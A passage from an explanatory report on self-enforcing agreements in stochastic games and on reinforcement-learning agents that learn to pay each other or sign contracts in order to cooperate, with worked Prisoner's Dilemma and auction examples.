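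In games like this, players could in principle base their actions on everything that has happened so far. Goldlücke and Kranz prove that they don't need to. Every payoff that the players can reach in equilibrium is also available from what the paper calls a simple equilibrium, which specifies:

- payments at the very start,
- a joint action for each state and the payments that follow it, and
- for each player, a joint action in each state that punishes that player for refusing to pay.

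After one period of punishment, the players give the offender another chance to pay. If the offender does, they return to the normal plan. (The theorem considers equilibria in which players don't randomise and respond only to what everyone can see.)

Simple equilibria are enough because money can replace other rewards and punishments. Instead of rewarding a player with better treatment later, the others can pay her the equivalent now and keep playing the joint action that is best for the group. The players can divide the total differently by changing only the initial payments.

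Let U(x) be the largest total that the players can sustain from state x, and vᵢ(x) the lowest payoff to which the others can credibly hold player i. In equilibrium, the players can therefore reach any division that adds up to U(x) or less and gives each player i at least vᵢ(x). In state 2 of the reversible game with γ = 0.9, U is 20 and both minimums are 0, so the players can divide the 20 in any way, including the coco division of 10 each.

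When everyone can see all the actions, the players can sustain joint action a in state x if

R(x, a) + γ E[U(x′)] ≥ Σᵢ max [rᵢ + γ E[vᵢ(x′)]].

R is the players' total immediate reward, x′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. On the right side, each player i in turn takes her best action while the others keep to a, and then receives her punishment payoff. The condition compares totals because a player with a strong reason to cooperate can pay one with a weaker reason.

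For staying in state 2 of the reversible game, the left side is 2/(1 − γ). The right side is 3, because player 1 could get 0 by leaving and player 2 could keep this period's 3 and get nothing later. The condition is therefore 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, or γ ≥ 1/3, as before. For the irreversible move, the left side is 2γ/(1 − γ) and the right side is 3γ/(1 − γ), so no discount factor is high enough.

U and v depend on which joint actions the players can sustain, and the condition for sustaining an action depends on U and v. Goldlücke and Kranz solve this by elimination:

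1. Treat every joint action in every state as possible.
2. Calculate the largest total from each state using these actions. This is an ordinary problem for a single decision-maker.
3. For each player, find the punishment that leaves that player worst off, allowing for the player's best response over the whole future.
4. Remove every joint action that fails the condition. If all the actions chosen in steps 2 and 3 remain, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

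Removing actions can only lower the totals and make punishments milder, so an action that fails once would also fail later. When players see only an imperfect signal of each other's actions, Goldlücke and Kranz instead approximate U and v from above and below.

One test of the exact method used two firms that sell mineral water from reservoirs, which refill by a random amount each period. The game has 441 states, but the method needed only eight rounds and less than a minute on an ordinary notebook computer bought in 2013. In the best agreement for the firms, prices fall at first as reserves grow, because there is more water to sell. Prices rise again when both reservoirs are nearly full, because each firm can then threaten to flood the market, which makes it easier to keep the other from undercutting the agreed price.

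Greater patience usually makes promises easier to keep, but not always. In another of their examples, a worker can spend time looking for a better outside option. A more patient worker gains more from searching, so the employer has less power to punish them and must give them a larger share of the gains. Once the discount factor γ passes a certain level, the set of possible agreements shrinks as γ rises further.

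### Fines instead of punishment

Punishment usually also hurts the player who carries it out. If player 2 misses a payment at γ = 0.9 and player 1 leaves permanently, each loses 10. Player 1 could instead demand a fine at the start of the next period and leave only if player 2 refuses. The fine has to be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2, to cancel his gain from not paying. He would pay up to 10, which is what the rest of the relationship is worth to him. If he pays, the game stays in state 2 and the pair lose nothing.

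The fine works only if the players would carry out the punishment behind it, and they may need a reward to do so. Goldlücke and Kranz show this by changing the durable-product example so that the employer can see whether the product exists but not how hard the worker tried. The worker then makes no effort at any discount factor, because the employer won't pay once the product exists, and paying when it doesn't exist would reward idleness.

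Now suppose the worker can destroy the finished product at a cost of k. Full effort becomes possible if

(1 − γ)(γc + k) ≤ γ² and (1 − γ)c ≤ γ².

With γ = 0.9 and both costs equal to 1, the left sides are 0.19 and 0.1, well below 0.81. The employer pays for the finished product because the worker would otherwise destroy it. The worker would do so because the two would then cooperate on a replacement, and the worker's share of the gains would cover the cost of destruction. Threatening to end all cooperation would fail, because a worker with no future in the relationship would have no reason to spend k on destroying the product.

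### Promised bonuses

Economists call these self-enforcing agreements relational contracts. A typical example is a bonus for good work that both sides can recognise but no court could verify. Goldlücke and Kranz build on a 2003 result by the economist Jonathan Levin. He showed that employers and workers in an unchanging environment can use the same pay rule in every period, rather than a complicated scheme that depends on past events.

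The reversible two-state game is nearly the same problem. Suppose a worker's effort costs 1 per period and is worth 3 to the employer, so the relationship produces a gain of 2 per period. If the two can set the fixed wage freely, they can use it to divide the gain and use the bonus to motivate effort. A bonus b is then self-enforcing if it is no larger than the future gain that the two would lose by separating:

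b ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ).

The bonus must be at least 1 to cover the cost of effort, which again requires γ ≥ 1/3. If effort is hidden and both sides see a signal that is correct nine times in ten, the bonus must be at least 1.25, as in the earlier court example, and γ must be at least about 0.38. Less accurate signals require larger bonuses, and therefore a more valuable relationship.

Levin found that when effort is hidden, the best contracts need only two levels of pay, one with a bonus and one without. If the employer judges the performance, it could save money by claiming that the work was poor. The best contracts then end the relationship after the employer reports poor work. The employer loses from this too, so it no longer gains by lying.

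The size of a credible bonus may also change with business conditions. DeVaro, Kim and Vikander (2014) show in *Pay-for-(Persistent)-Luck* that a firm relying on a relational contract can promise its chief executive a larger bonus in good times than in bad. How much larger depends on how long good times tend to last. With an enforceable contract, the bonus would be the same in both. They also estimate their model on executive pay data and report evidence that firms use self-enforcing contracts.

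Most real agreements are only partly enforceable. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* models contracts that combine externally enforced terms with terms the parties have to enforce themselves. For example, it seeks to explain why managers in many organisations routinely let employees bend strict formal rules about attendance. Watson, in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, adds that all enforcement is ultimately self-enforcement, since courts and other third parties have incentives of their own. Models that treat promises as binding leave those incentives out.

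### When the players can renegotiate

Player 2 pays in state 2 because player 1 will leave if he doesn't. But once he has missed a payment, they would both do better if she stayed. He could suggest that they carry on as before, and if he expects her to agree, he has no reason to pay. Her leaving for only one period would hardly deter him, because he saves 2 by not paying and loses less than 1 from her absence.

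A fine makes her less likely to forgive him. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both expect him to pay a fine of 10 before they return to normal. Forgiving him immediately is worth 10 to her. Leaving for one period, then collecting the fine and resuming the old arrangement, is worth 0.9 × (10 + 10) = 18, so she would turn down his suggestion. Once he has paid, they return to the arrangement with the highest total, so no new agreement could benefit both of them.

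However, this works only if they both believe that past behaviour will affect what they agree next. If they always bargain as equals, regardless of who broke the last agreement, she can't expect to collect a fine and he has little to fear from breaking his promise. Goldlücke and Kranz don't require their equilibria to survive renegotiation, so their set may include promises that wouldn't hold between players who can easily renegotiate. A model's predictions about whether people keep their promises can therefore depend on how they are assumed to bargain after somebody breaks one.

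### Promising future behaviour instead of money

Players who can't transfer reward can still promise to treat each other well later. The methods based on action values couldn't represent such promises, because they stored only one value per player for each state. *Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) stores a set instead. The set V(x) contains every combination of payoffs that the players could reach in equilibrium from state x. A credible promise is then a choice of one combination from the next state's set.

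Their algorithm, which builds on earlier work by Murray and Gordon, starts with sets that are far too large and shrinks them. For each joint action a, it first finds all the payoffs that the players could get by taking a and then keeping some promise:

Q(x, a) = {r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x, a, x′) u(x′), with each u(x′) chosen from V(x′)}.

It then considers every way of randomising over joint actions and promises, and keeps those in which no player would gain by disobeying if the others responded with the harshest punishment available. The payoffs that remain form the new V(x). Repeating this removes promises that depended on other promises the players couldn't keep.

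Mac Dermed and Isbell illustrate the idea with the breakup game, in which two players take turns to pass or exit. Nobody earns anything until one of them exits. If player 1 exits, she gets 1 and player 2 gets −2. If player 2 exits, she gets 2 and he gets −1. Player 1 therefore wants player 2 to exit, while player 2 would rather nobody did. The discount factor is 0.9.

If both players passed forever, player 2 would lose nothing. But player 1 can threaten to exit on her next turn if he passes. Her exit would be worth 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 to him now, so he prefers to exit himself and get −1. Discounted to player 1's turn one period earlier, his exit is worth 1.8 to her and −0.9 to him.

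He does better when she always passes and he exits with a probability of about 0.19 on each of his turns, which gives her 1 and him −0.5. (Mac Dermed and Isbell give the probability as 0.55, but that would not produce these payoffs.) She can guarantee herself 1 by exiting immediately. The equilibrium payoffs on her turn are these two points, the point (1, −2) where she exits at once, and all weighted averages of the three.

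Her threat raises the same problem as before. If he passes when he should have exited, she gets 1 by exiting, but she could expect 1.8 by waiting if she thought he would exit on his next turn. The algorithm's tests used the harshest possible threats, including ones that hurt the players who carry them out. In *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues (2011) note that players might not want to carry out such threats, and describe a modification that excludes threats they wouldn't carry out.

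Storing the sets can take a lot of memory, because their boundaries may need an unlimited number of corners. Mac Dermed and Isbell enclose each set in a slightly larger shape with a fixed number of sides, so they never discard an equilibrium. They stop when no set shrinks by more than a chosen amount ε. At that point, no player can gain more than ε/(1 − γ) by breaking the agreement. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, but the method becomes impractical beyond about 15 joint actions or four players.

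MacDermed and colleagues reduced the work by using the same directions for the sides of every set, so each set is just a list of distances. Each update then becomes a series of linear programs, and the solution from one round is a good starting point for the next. In tests on random games with two players and two actions each, the method was about 240 times faster. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of players, because the number of joint actions does.

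Players who don't know the game in advance have to learn how to cooperate and how to punish. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, designed learning algorithms that pursue the highest total reward and punish another player who stops doing so. The punishment lasts for a limited time so that one mistake doesn't end cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners came to cooperate, while a learner that pursued only its own reward ended up in mutual defection when paired with one of them. The learners couldn't see each other's strategies, so they used a statistical test to decide whether the other was cooperating.

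### What voluntary payments add

Payments help most when the players have unequal reasons to cooperate. Goldlücke and Kranz give an example in which two players repeat this Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 2 | −3, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −1 | 0, 1 |

If any defection leads to permanent mutual defection, the row player cooperates when 4 ≥ 5(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 0.2, and the column player cooperates when 2 ≥ 6(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 0.8. If the row player pays the column player the equivalent of 1.5 per period, the row player keeps 2.5, the column player gets 3.5, and both are willing to cooperate when γ ≥ 0.5. These payoffs are also the coco values, so in this game the payment an arbitrator would recommend is the one that sustains cooperation at the lowest γ.

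Without payments, the players could partly offset the difference by letting the column player defect occasionally. At γ = 0.7, for example, they can sustain an agreement in which the column player defects every fourth period while the row player still cooperates. This gives the column player a larger share but reduces the total in each of those periods from 6 to 3.

The breakup game involves a similar loss. Without payments, the players can raise player 2's payoff from −0.9 to −0.5 only by delaying his exit, which reduces their total from 0.9 to 0.5. With voluntary payments, player 1 could give him 0.8 before passing, and he could exit on his next turn. She would get 1, the same as with the delayed exit, he would get −0.1, and the total would stay at 0.9.

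If the players are in symmetric positions, payments may not make cooperation any easier. In Goldlücke and Kranz's symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma with two states, mutual cooperation requires a discount factor of at least about 0.36 with or without payments. Payments in this game only widen the range of ways to divide the payoffs.

Payments also make equilibrium payoffs much easier to compute. With payments, the largest total payoff and each player's minimum payoff describe all the equilibrium payoffs in each state of a two-player game. An algorithm therefore needs to find only these three numbers for each state, whereas without payments it has to trace the whole boundary of the set of payoffs. On a version of the mineral-water game with 25 states and γ = 0.9, Goldlücke and Kranz's method took 0.04 seconds, while a leading method for games without payments took 317 seconds.

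Allowing voluntary payments never removes an equilibrium, because the players can always pay nothing and ignore any money they receive. Jackson and Wilkie's binding promises could destroy a good equilibrium because a player could use a promise to change the other player's incentives before they acted. A voluntary payment can't do this, since the recipient can keep the money and act as before.

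## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to pay each other to cooperate?

A reinforcement-learning agent plays a game over many episodes and adjusts its policy, which sets the probability of each action in each situation, to earn more reward. Coco-Q uses this kind of learning to calculate the payments an arbitrator would recommend. Researchers have also let agents give reward away as they choose, to see whether the agents would discover useful payments on their own.

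A selfish agent tends to learn not to give rewards to other agents, because standard algorithms judge an action only by the rewards that follow it in the same episode. Suppose one agent gives another 2 each time the other does something helpful. The giver loses 2 immediately. The recipient learns only from rewards it has received, not from promised ones, and each update makes the helpful action only slightly more likely. Most of the benefit to the giver therefore comes in later episodes, where its updates don't credit it to the gift.

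In 2020, Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup studied a simple design called gifting, in which giving reward is one of the actions an agent can choose. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues report that gifting can improve cooperation during certain phases of training. But they argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning when to give, and they propose a method that takes the recipient's learning into account.

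### Learning through the recipient's update

In a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has an ordinary policy that chooses actions and learns from all the agent's rewards, including payments from others. Each agent also has a separate neural network, the incentive function, that takes the other agents' actions as input and sets a payment for each of them.

Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2. Write θ for the numbers that define agent 2's policy and η for the numbers that define agent 1's incentive function. Training repeats four steps:

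1. The agents play an episode, in which agent 2 receives the game's rewards plus agent 1's payments.
2. Agent 2 updates its policy to θ′ = θ + β Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ) Gₜ(η). Here β is the learning rate, π(aₜ) is the probability of the action it took at step t, and Gₜ is its discounted reward from that step onwards, including payments.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies, and agent 1 records the reward J₁ that it earns from the game itself.
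4. Agent 1 adjusts η in the direction that would have increased J₁.

The last step uses the chain rule:

∇η J₁ = (∇η θ′)ᵀ ∇θ′ J₁, where ∇η θ′ = β Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ) (∇η Gₜ)ᵀ.

Moving θ in the direction ∇θ log π(aₜ) makes the action aₜ more likely. Agent 2 moves θ further in that direction when the reward following the action is higher, and a larger payment raises that reward. The first factor, ∇η θ′, therefore measures how a change in the payments would have changed agent 2's new policy. The second factor, ∇θ′ J₁, measures how that change in policy would have affected agent 1. Their product is the effect of the payments on agent 1 after one round of learning, which an ordinary algorithm leaves out.

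Yang and colleagues work this out exactly for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Let θ now be the probability that agent 2 cooperates, and suppose agent 1 pays c for cooperation and d for defection. Agent 2's update is

θ′ = θ + k(c − d − 1),

where k depends on the learning rate and the discount factor. Raising c by 1 raises θ′ by k, which is worth 2k per round to agent 1. Agent 1 therefore keeps raising c and lowering d. Once c − d exceeds 1, agent 2 becomes more likely to cooperate with every update. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in this way.

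But the proof leaves out the cost of giving. Suppose agent 1 had to bear the full cost, and agent 2 currently cooperates half the time. Raising c by 1 would then cost agent 1 an average of 0.5 per round now and bring in 2k per round after the update. This would be worthwhile only if k were above 0.25, meaning that a single update could raise agent 2's probability of cooperating by more than 25 percentage points. With smaller updates, agent 1 would cut its payments, even though cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1 and costs agent 2 only 1. This is because the method counts the benefit of only one update, while the benefit of a lasting payment builds up over many.

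Yang and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. If the cost had too much weight, it drove the payments to zero before either agent could learn what the payments achieved. The researchers gave the cost no weight in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a weight of 1/10,000 in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. In the Escape Room, the lever-and-door game, they gave it full weight but a tenth of the learning rate they used for the benefit.

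LIO's payments are not quite side payments, because in all three games the cost affects only the training of the incentive function and never reduces the reward that the giver's policy learns from.

### Results in the Escape Room and Cleanup

In the three-player Escape Room, two agents must each lose 1 at the lever for the third to earn 10 at the door, so the best total is 8. In the two-player version, only one agent has to pull the lever, so the best total is 9. An agent also loses 1 if it moves when too few agents are at the lever.

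Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best total in both versions. Agents that used policy gradients, the same basic learning method without payments, either stayed where they were or went straight for the door, and their total was negative. Yang and colleagues also tested agents with an ordinary give-reward action, as in gifting. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied greatly between runs. Results also varied greatly for agents that could give reward and used LOLA, a method in which an agent influences other agents' learning through its own actions.

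By the end of training, agents that left through the door were still paying those that pulled the lever, while the lever-pullers paid almost nothing. The payments were too small to match the coco division. In the two-player game, neither player has a relative advantage, so the coco value is 4.5 each, and the player who leaves would have to pay the other 5.5 to reach it. Yang and colleagues capped payments at 2 per step, which is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile but leaves most of the gain with the agent at the door.

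The standard version of LIO needs access to the recipient's policy and learning rule. Another version estimates the recipient's policy from its behaviour, although it still needs access to the recipient's observations and rewards. This version also solved both Escape Room games, but more slowly.

In five runs of Cleanup with two agents, one LIO agent learned to clean the river while the other collected almost all the apples and paid for the cleaning. Together they earned nearly as much as a single controller that Yang and colleagues trained to maximise the joint reward. Late in training, the harvesting agent also paid for shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because its partner no longer missed, so training had stopped correcting this error.

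When only one agent could pay, the outcome was less cooperative. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the LIO agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate. Jackson and Wilkie's analysis predicts the same behaviour from a player when only that player can make promises. LIO recipients can't refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit others.

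### When the rewards change

The cap on LIO's payments has to be high enough to make up for the reward a player loses by cooperating. Yang and colleagues set the cap at 3 in their Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player loses 1 by cooperating. If every reward in the game were ten times as large, a player would lose 10, and even the maximum payment of 3 would be too small. But the players' strategic positions would be the same, and two people bargaining over a payment would multiply it by 10.

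Methods with a fixed payment have the same weakness. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), which Thomy Phan and co-authors introduced in 2022, agents acknowledge each other's behaviour by exchanging tokens that count as reward. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. A token of size x changes the payoffs as follows:

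| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + 2x | S + x |
| **Defect** | T − x | P |

Cooperation is at least as good as defection, whatever the other agent does, if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so a token of 1 is enough. If the payoffs become ten times as large and the token stays at 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets −8 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so agents defect. The tokens also create reward, since they raise each agent's payoff from mutual cooperation by 2x without deducting it from anyone.

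Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace the fixed token with an amount that depends on the agents' current rewards. In their method, DRIVE, agents exchange information after every step:

1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current round of training, and sends back the difference.
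3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report, a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, who gets −1. If the defector keeps exploiting the cooperator, the cooperator's average is also −1. The defector sends 4 and the cooperator replies with −1 − 4 = −5, which leaves the defector with 4 − 5 = −1 and the cooperator with −1 + 5 = 4. This swaps their payoffs, so cooperating now gives more than defecting: 2 rather than −1 against a cooperator, and 4 rather than 0 against a defector.

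The same exchange works in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the differences between them by ten, and adding the same amount to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation remains dominant after any such change, provided that it applies equally to all agents, but they don't prove that learning agents will converge to cooperation.

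The proof also relies on the cooperator's average having fallen to the exploited payoff. After a long period of mutual cooperation, that average is still about 2, so a single defection brings a reply of about −2 and leaves the defector with 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. The penalty grows only as repeated defection lowers the cooperator's average. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one lucky or unlucky step wouldn't trigger a large transfer.

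### Results under changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a game in which 12 agents harvest apples that can run out. They ran each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in both coin games and the apple game, and DRIVE was competitive with the other methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

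They then changed the size of the rewards during training, without adjusting any method's settings:

| Change in rewards | DRIVE | MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise to five times the original | Little effect | Held up only in the apple game |
| Decay to about 2% of the original | Little effect | Less cooperation |
| Steps from 10 to about 14 times the original | Little effect | Less cooperation |
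| Repeated swings down to almost zero | Brief dips, then recovery | Less cooperation |

LIO coped with all four changes in the four-agent coin game but became much less cooperative in the other games.

Some of these failures occur because the payments are too small. At ten times the original rewards, neither MATE's token of 1 nor LIO's cap of 3 makes up for what an agent loses by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But MATE also did worse when rewards shrank, although a token of 1 should then have been more than enough, possibly because the token outweighed the game's own rewards. Nobody retuned the rival methods, so the results show how sensitive those methods are to reward size, and a new token or cap might restore cooperation.

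DRIVE has a different weakness in that it relies on agents to follow the exchange rule honestly. A defector that doesn't report its reward never receives a negative reply, so in the example it keeps the 4 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward, but Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. False replies can also penalise agents that have done nothing wrong.

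The rule compares rewards between agents, so it can also take reward from an agent that earns more for other reasons, such as greater skill. Altmann and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that the agents are alike. With more than two agents, the transfers may not balance. If one agent exploits two others, it loses only the larger of the two differences in reward, while each victim receives the difference between its own reward and the exploiter's.

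### Buying help with a separate currency

*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested payments in a currency with no reward value. Two agents take turns over 20 steps. The active agent can help, which gives it a reward of −1 and the other agent 100, or do nothing, which gives both 0. Each agent uses ordinary Q-learning and learns only from its own rewards.

After 5,000 episodes without payments, neither agent helped, and both earned 0. Helping always lowers the active agent's reward by 1, and an agent that can't observe past behaviour can't reward earlier help.

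In the other version, each agent starts with one unit of currency and can observe both balances. Before the active agent acts, the other agent may pay it one unit, and the active agent must then help. After 5,000 episodes, the agents had learned to pay at every step by passing one unit back and forth. Each helped 10 times and received help 10 times, for a return of 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990.

This was a much easier learning problem than the Escape Room. Paying guarantees the recipient's help, so the payer receives 100 in the same step instead of waiting for the recipient to learn. The payment also isn't deducted from the payer's reward. Lu and colleagues don't report how many times they ran this experiment.

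The payments work only because the active agent must accept an offer and help. If it could refuse, or take the money and do nothing, a self-interested agent wouldn't help in the last step, because the currency has no further use. Money earned in the step before would then buy nothing, so the agent wouldn't help in that step either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step. The agents could learn this because they know which step they are in. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to buy help when a sale is binding, but not that they would learn to honour one that isn't.

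Lu and colleagues fixed the price at one unit and left open how to set prices. In this game, the price doesn't affect how the agents share the gains, because the currency doesn't count as reward and both agents have the same number of turns.

### Who sets the size of the payment

In each of these designs, the programmer determines at least part of what the agents pay:

| Method | Payment | What the proofs cover | What the simulations show |
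|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | Learned, up to a cap chosen for each game | Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if giving is free | Near-best totals in the Escape Room and Cleanup |
| MATE | A fixed token | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the token is large enough | Cooperation that usually weakens when rewards change |
| DRIVE | A fixed formula | Dominance of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agents follow the rule | Cooperation in four games, mostly unaffected by changing rewards |
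| Lu and colleagues' currency | One unit | Nothing about payments | Full cooperation in one two-agent game |

LIO comes closest to having agents work out for themselves how much to pay, but it reduces the cost of giving. DRIVE removes the need to choose an amount, but its agents don't decide whether to pay.

### When users choose the payments

A user could also choose the payments their agent makes. Advertisers already use automated agents that bid in thousands or even millions of auctions an hour. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies whether such users would want their agents to pay each other.

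Each user first chooses a payment policy, which sets what the user's agent will pay each of the other agents after every combination of actions. The policies then stay fixed while the agents play the game repeatedly and learn from their rewards and payments. Kolumbus and colleagues assume that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run each agent earns on average at least as much as it would have by always taking the single best action against what the others actually did. Such an agent almost never plays a strictly dominated action once it has had time to learn.

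This setup is close to Jackson and Wilkie's model, except that learning agents play the second stage. In their model, no fixed pair of promises is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because each player can cancel the other's promise.

Kolumbus and colleagues cap payments at M. With this cap, there is an equilibrium where the row user has her agent defect and pay the other agent slightly more than 1 for cooperating. She also commits her agent to paying the full M whenever it cooperates itself. The column user can refund at most M, so he has nothing left to make her agent cooperate. His best option is to let his own agent cooperate, which leaves him with slightly more than 0. There is a similar equilibrium with the roles reversed, and the theory doesn't determine which one the users will reach.

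Kolumbus and colleagues find two such equilibria in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1/3. In the better one, the payer gets almost 5/3 and the other player gets slightly more than 1/3.

They also give a general condition for when it is profitable to pay. Suppose that without payments the agents end up at outcome x. By paying, player i can profitably move them to outcome y if and only if

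w(y) − w(x) > Σⱼ [bⱼ(y) − uⱼ(x)],

where w is the total payoff, uⱼ(x) is what player j gets at x, bⱼ(y) is the most player j could get while the others play their parts in y, and the sum covers everyone except player i. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the total by 4. The other player could get 4 by defecting against a cooperator, so the right side is also 4, and paying for mutual cooperation brings no profit. If the payer defects and only the other player cooperates, the total rises by 3 and the right side is 0, so the payer gains 3.

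Like the outside party in k-implementation, a user can secure an outcome at almost no long-run cost if it is already an equilibrium. If that outcome has the highest total payoff and the agents would otherwise have settled on a worse one, at least one user gains by securing it.

### Who loses when bidders pay each other

With two players, each does at least as well in any equilibrium of the payment policies as without payments, because either could cancel the other's payments. With more players, two agents can make a deal that harms a third, who may have no profitable way to undo it. The seller in an auction can also lose.

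Suppose two learning agents bid for an item that their users value at 10 and 6. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the seller gets 6 if both agents bid their users' true values. The first user commits to paying 0.01 whenever the other agent bids zero, and to making a very large payment if her own agent bids anything other than 10. Her agent learns to bid 10. The other agent can't profit by outbidding it, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 0.01. The first user gets 9.99 per auction and the seller gets nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium, and that similar policies work with any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

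In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, learning agents of a common type converge to a price of 6 if they can't make payments. If the first bidder is the only one to offer a payment for bidding zero, the best amount is half the other bidder's value, or 3. Both agents then vary their bids between 0 and 3. The results per auction are approximately:

| | Without payments | With a payment of 3 for bidding zero |
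|---|---|---|
| First bidder | 4 | 4.9 |
| Second bidder | 0 | 3 |
| Seller | 6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9.1 |

The total falls because the second bidder now wins about 22% of the auctions despite valuing the item less. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that this loss is at most about 9% of the best total. They also prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment policies leaves both bidders better off and the seller worse off than without payments.

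Simulations of 100,000 auctions using a standard no-regret algorithm matched the bids and winning rates predicted by the first-price calculations. The payment was set to the amount the theory recommends, so the agents learned how to bid but not how much to pay. The model also assumes that users know the game and doesn't describe how they would find their policies.

Payments between automated traders already exist. Kolumbus and colleagues point to blockchain markets, where trading bots pay to have particular transactions processed first, sometimes as part of strategies that would be illegal in traditional markets.

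## What do binding contracts add for reinforcement-learning agents?

A LIO agent that could pay its partner without the partner's consent learned to defect while paying the partner to cooperate. A contract, by contrast, takes effect only if every agent accepts it. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, adds a negotiation to a stochastic game. One agent proposes a contract with zero-sum transfers θᵢ(x, a) that depend on the state x and the joint action a. Once the contract is accepted, agent i receives rᵢ(x, a) + θᵢ(x, a) at every step.

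A binding contract solves the earlier problem with an irreversible move. Player 1 wouldn't move for a promise that nobody enforced, but the contract can require player 2 to pay her when she moves.

### Why consent leads to efficient play

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that if agents fully observe the state and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes total reward.

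The reasoning is easiest to follow from the proposer's side. Let W be the largest total, and let eⱼ be what agent j gets if the agents play the original game. The proposer can write a contract with two parts. Any agent that departs from the best joint plan pays another agent a very large sum, so following the plan is dominant. Each of the other agents also pays or receives a fixed amount on signing, which leaves it with very slightly more than eⱼ. They all accept, and the proposer keeps almost

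W − Σⱼ eⱼ,

where the sum covers everyone except her. She can't get more than this, because the total can't exceed W and each of the others can get eⱼ by refusing. If she proposed a contract with a smaller total, she would bear the whole loss herself.

Unilateral promises fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player can secure almost 3 by promising alone, but the two players have only 4 to share. With contracts, a player who refuses gets 0, so 4 is enough to give both players at least what they would get by refusing.

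Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that no unilateral, unconditional commitment to an action leads to mutual cooperation in the same game. If the row player commits to cooperating, the column player still does better by defecting.

The argument for contracts requires that what happens after a refusal not depend on which contract the agents refused. Otherwise, the other agents might demand much more to accept an efficient contract than a wasteful one, and the proposer might propose the wasteful one. With three or more agents, it also helps if they answer in turn. If two agents answer simultaneously, both may refuse a good contract, because neither can bring it into force by accepting alone.

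### What the contract has to cover

Consent isn't enough if the set of contracts is too small. Suppose the row player proposes a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and consider three possible terms:

| Contract | Row player gets | Column player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone defector pays the other player 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The row player pays 1.1 if she defects and he cooperates | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
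| A lone defector pays 2.5, and the column player pays 1.9 on signing | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4 |

The column player would accept any of these contracts, because refusing leaves him with 0. If only the first contract is available, the row player proposes it and both cooperate. If the second is also available, she prefers it, and the total falls to 3. This closely resembles the promise that undermined cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model, and the column player's right to refuse doesn't prevent the loss. The third contract restores the full total because it lets her take her gain as a fixed payment instead of by defecting.

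Haupt and colleagues also find that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward in general, even when agents observe only part of the state. The example suggests that fixed payments matter here because a proposer who can attach one to any contract will choose the contract with the highest total reward. Having more contracts to choose from can't lower that total.

The penalties also work only if someone can detect a deviation. In the public-good version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a court knows how many units the players contributed but not who contributed them. Let the row player receive s if both contribute and t if only one does, with negative numbers for payments she makes. Neither player gains by withholding a unit if

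4 + t ≤ 2 + s for the row player, and

4 − t ≤ 2 − s for the column player.

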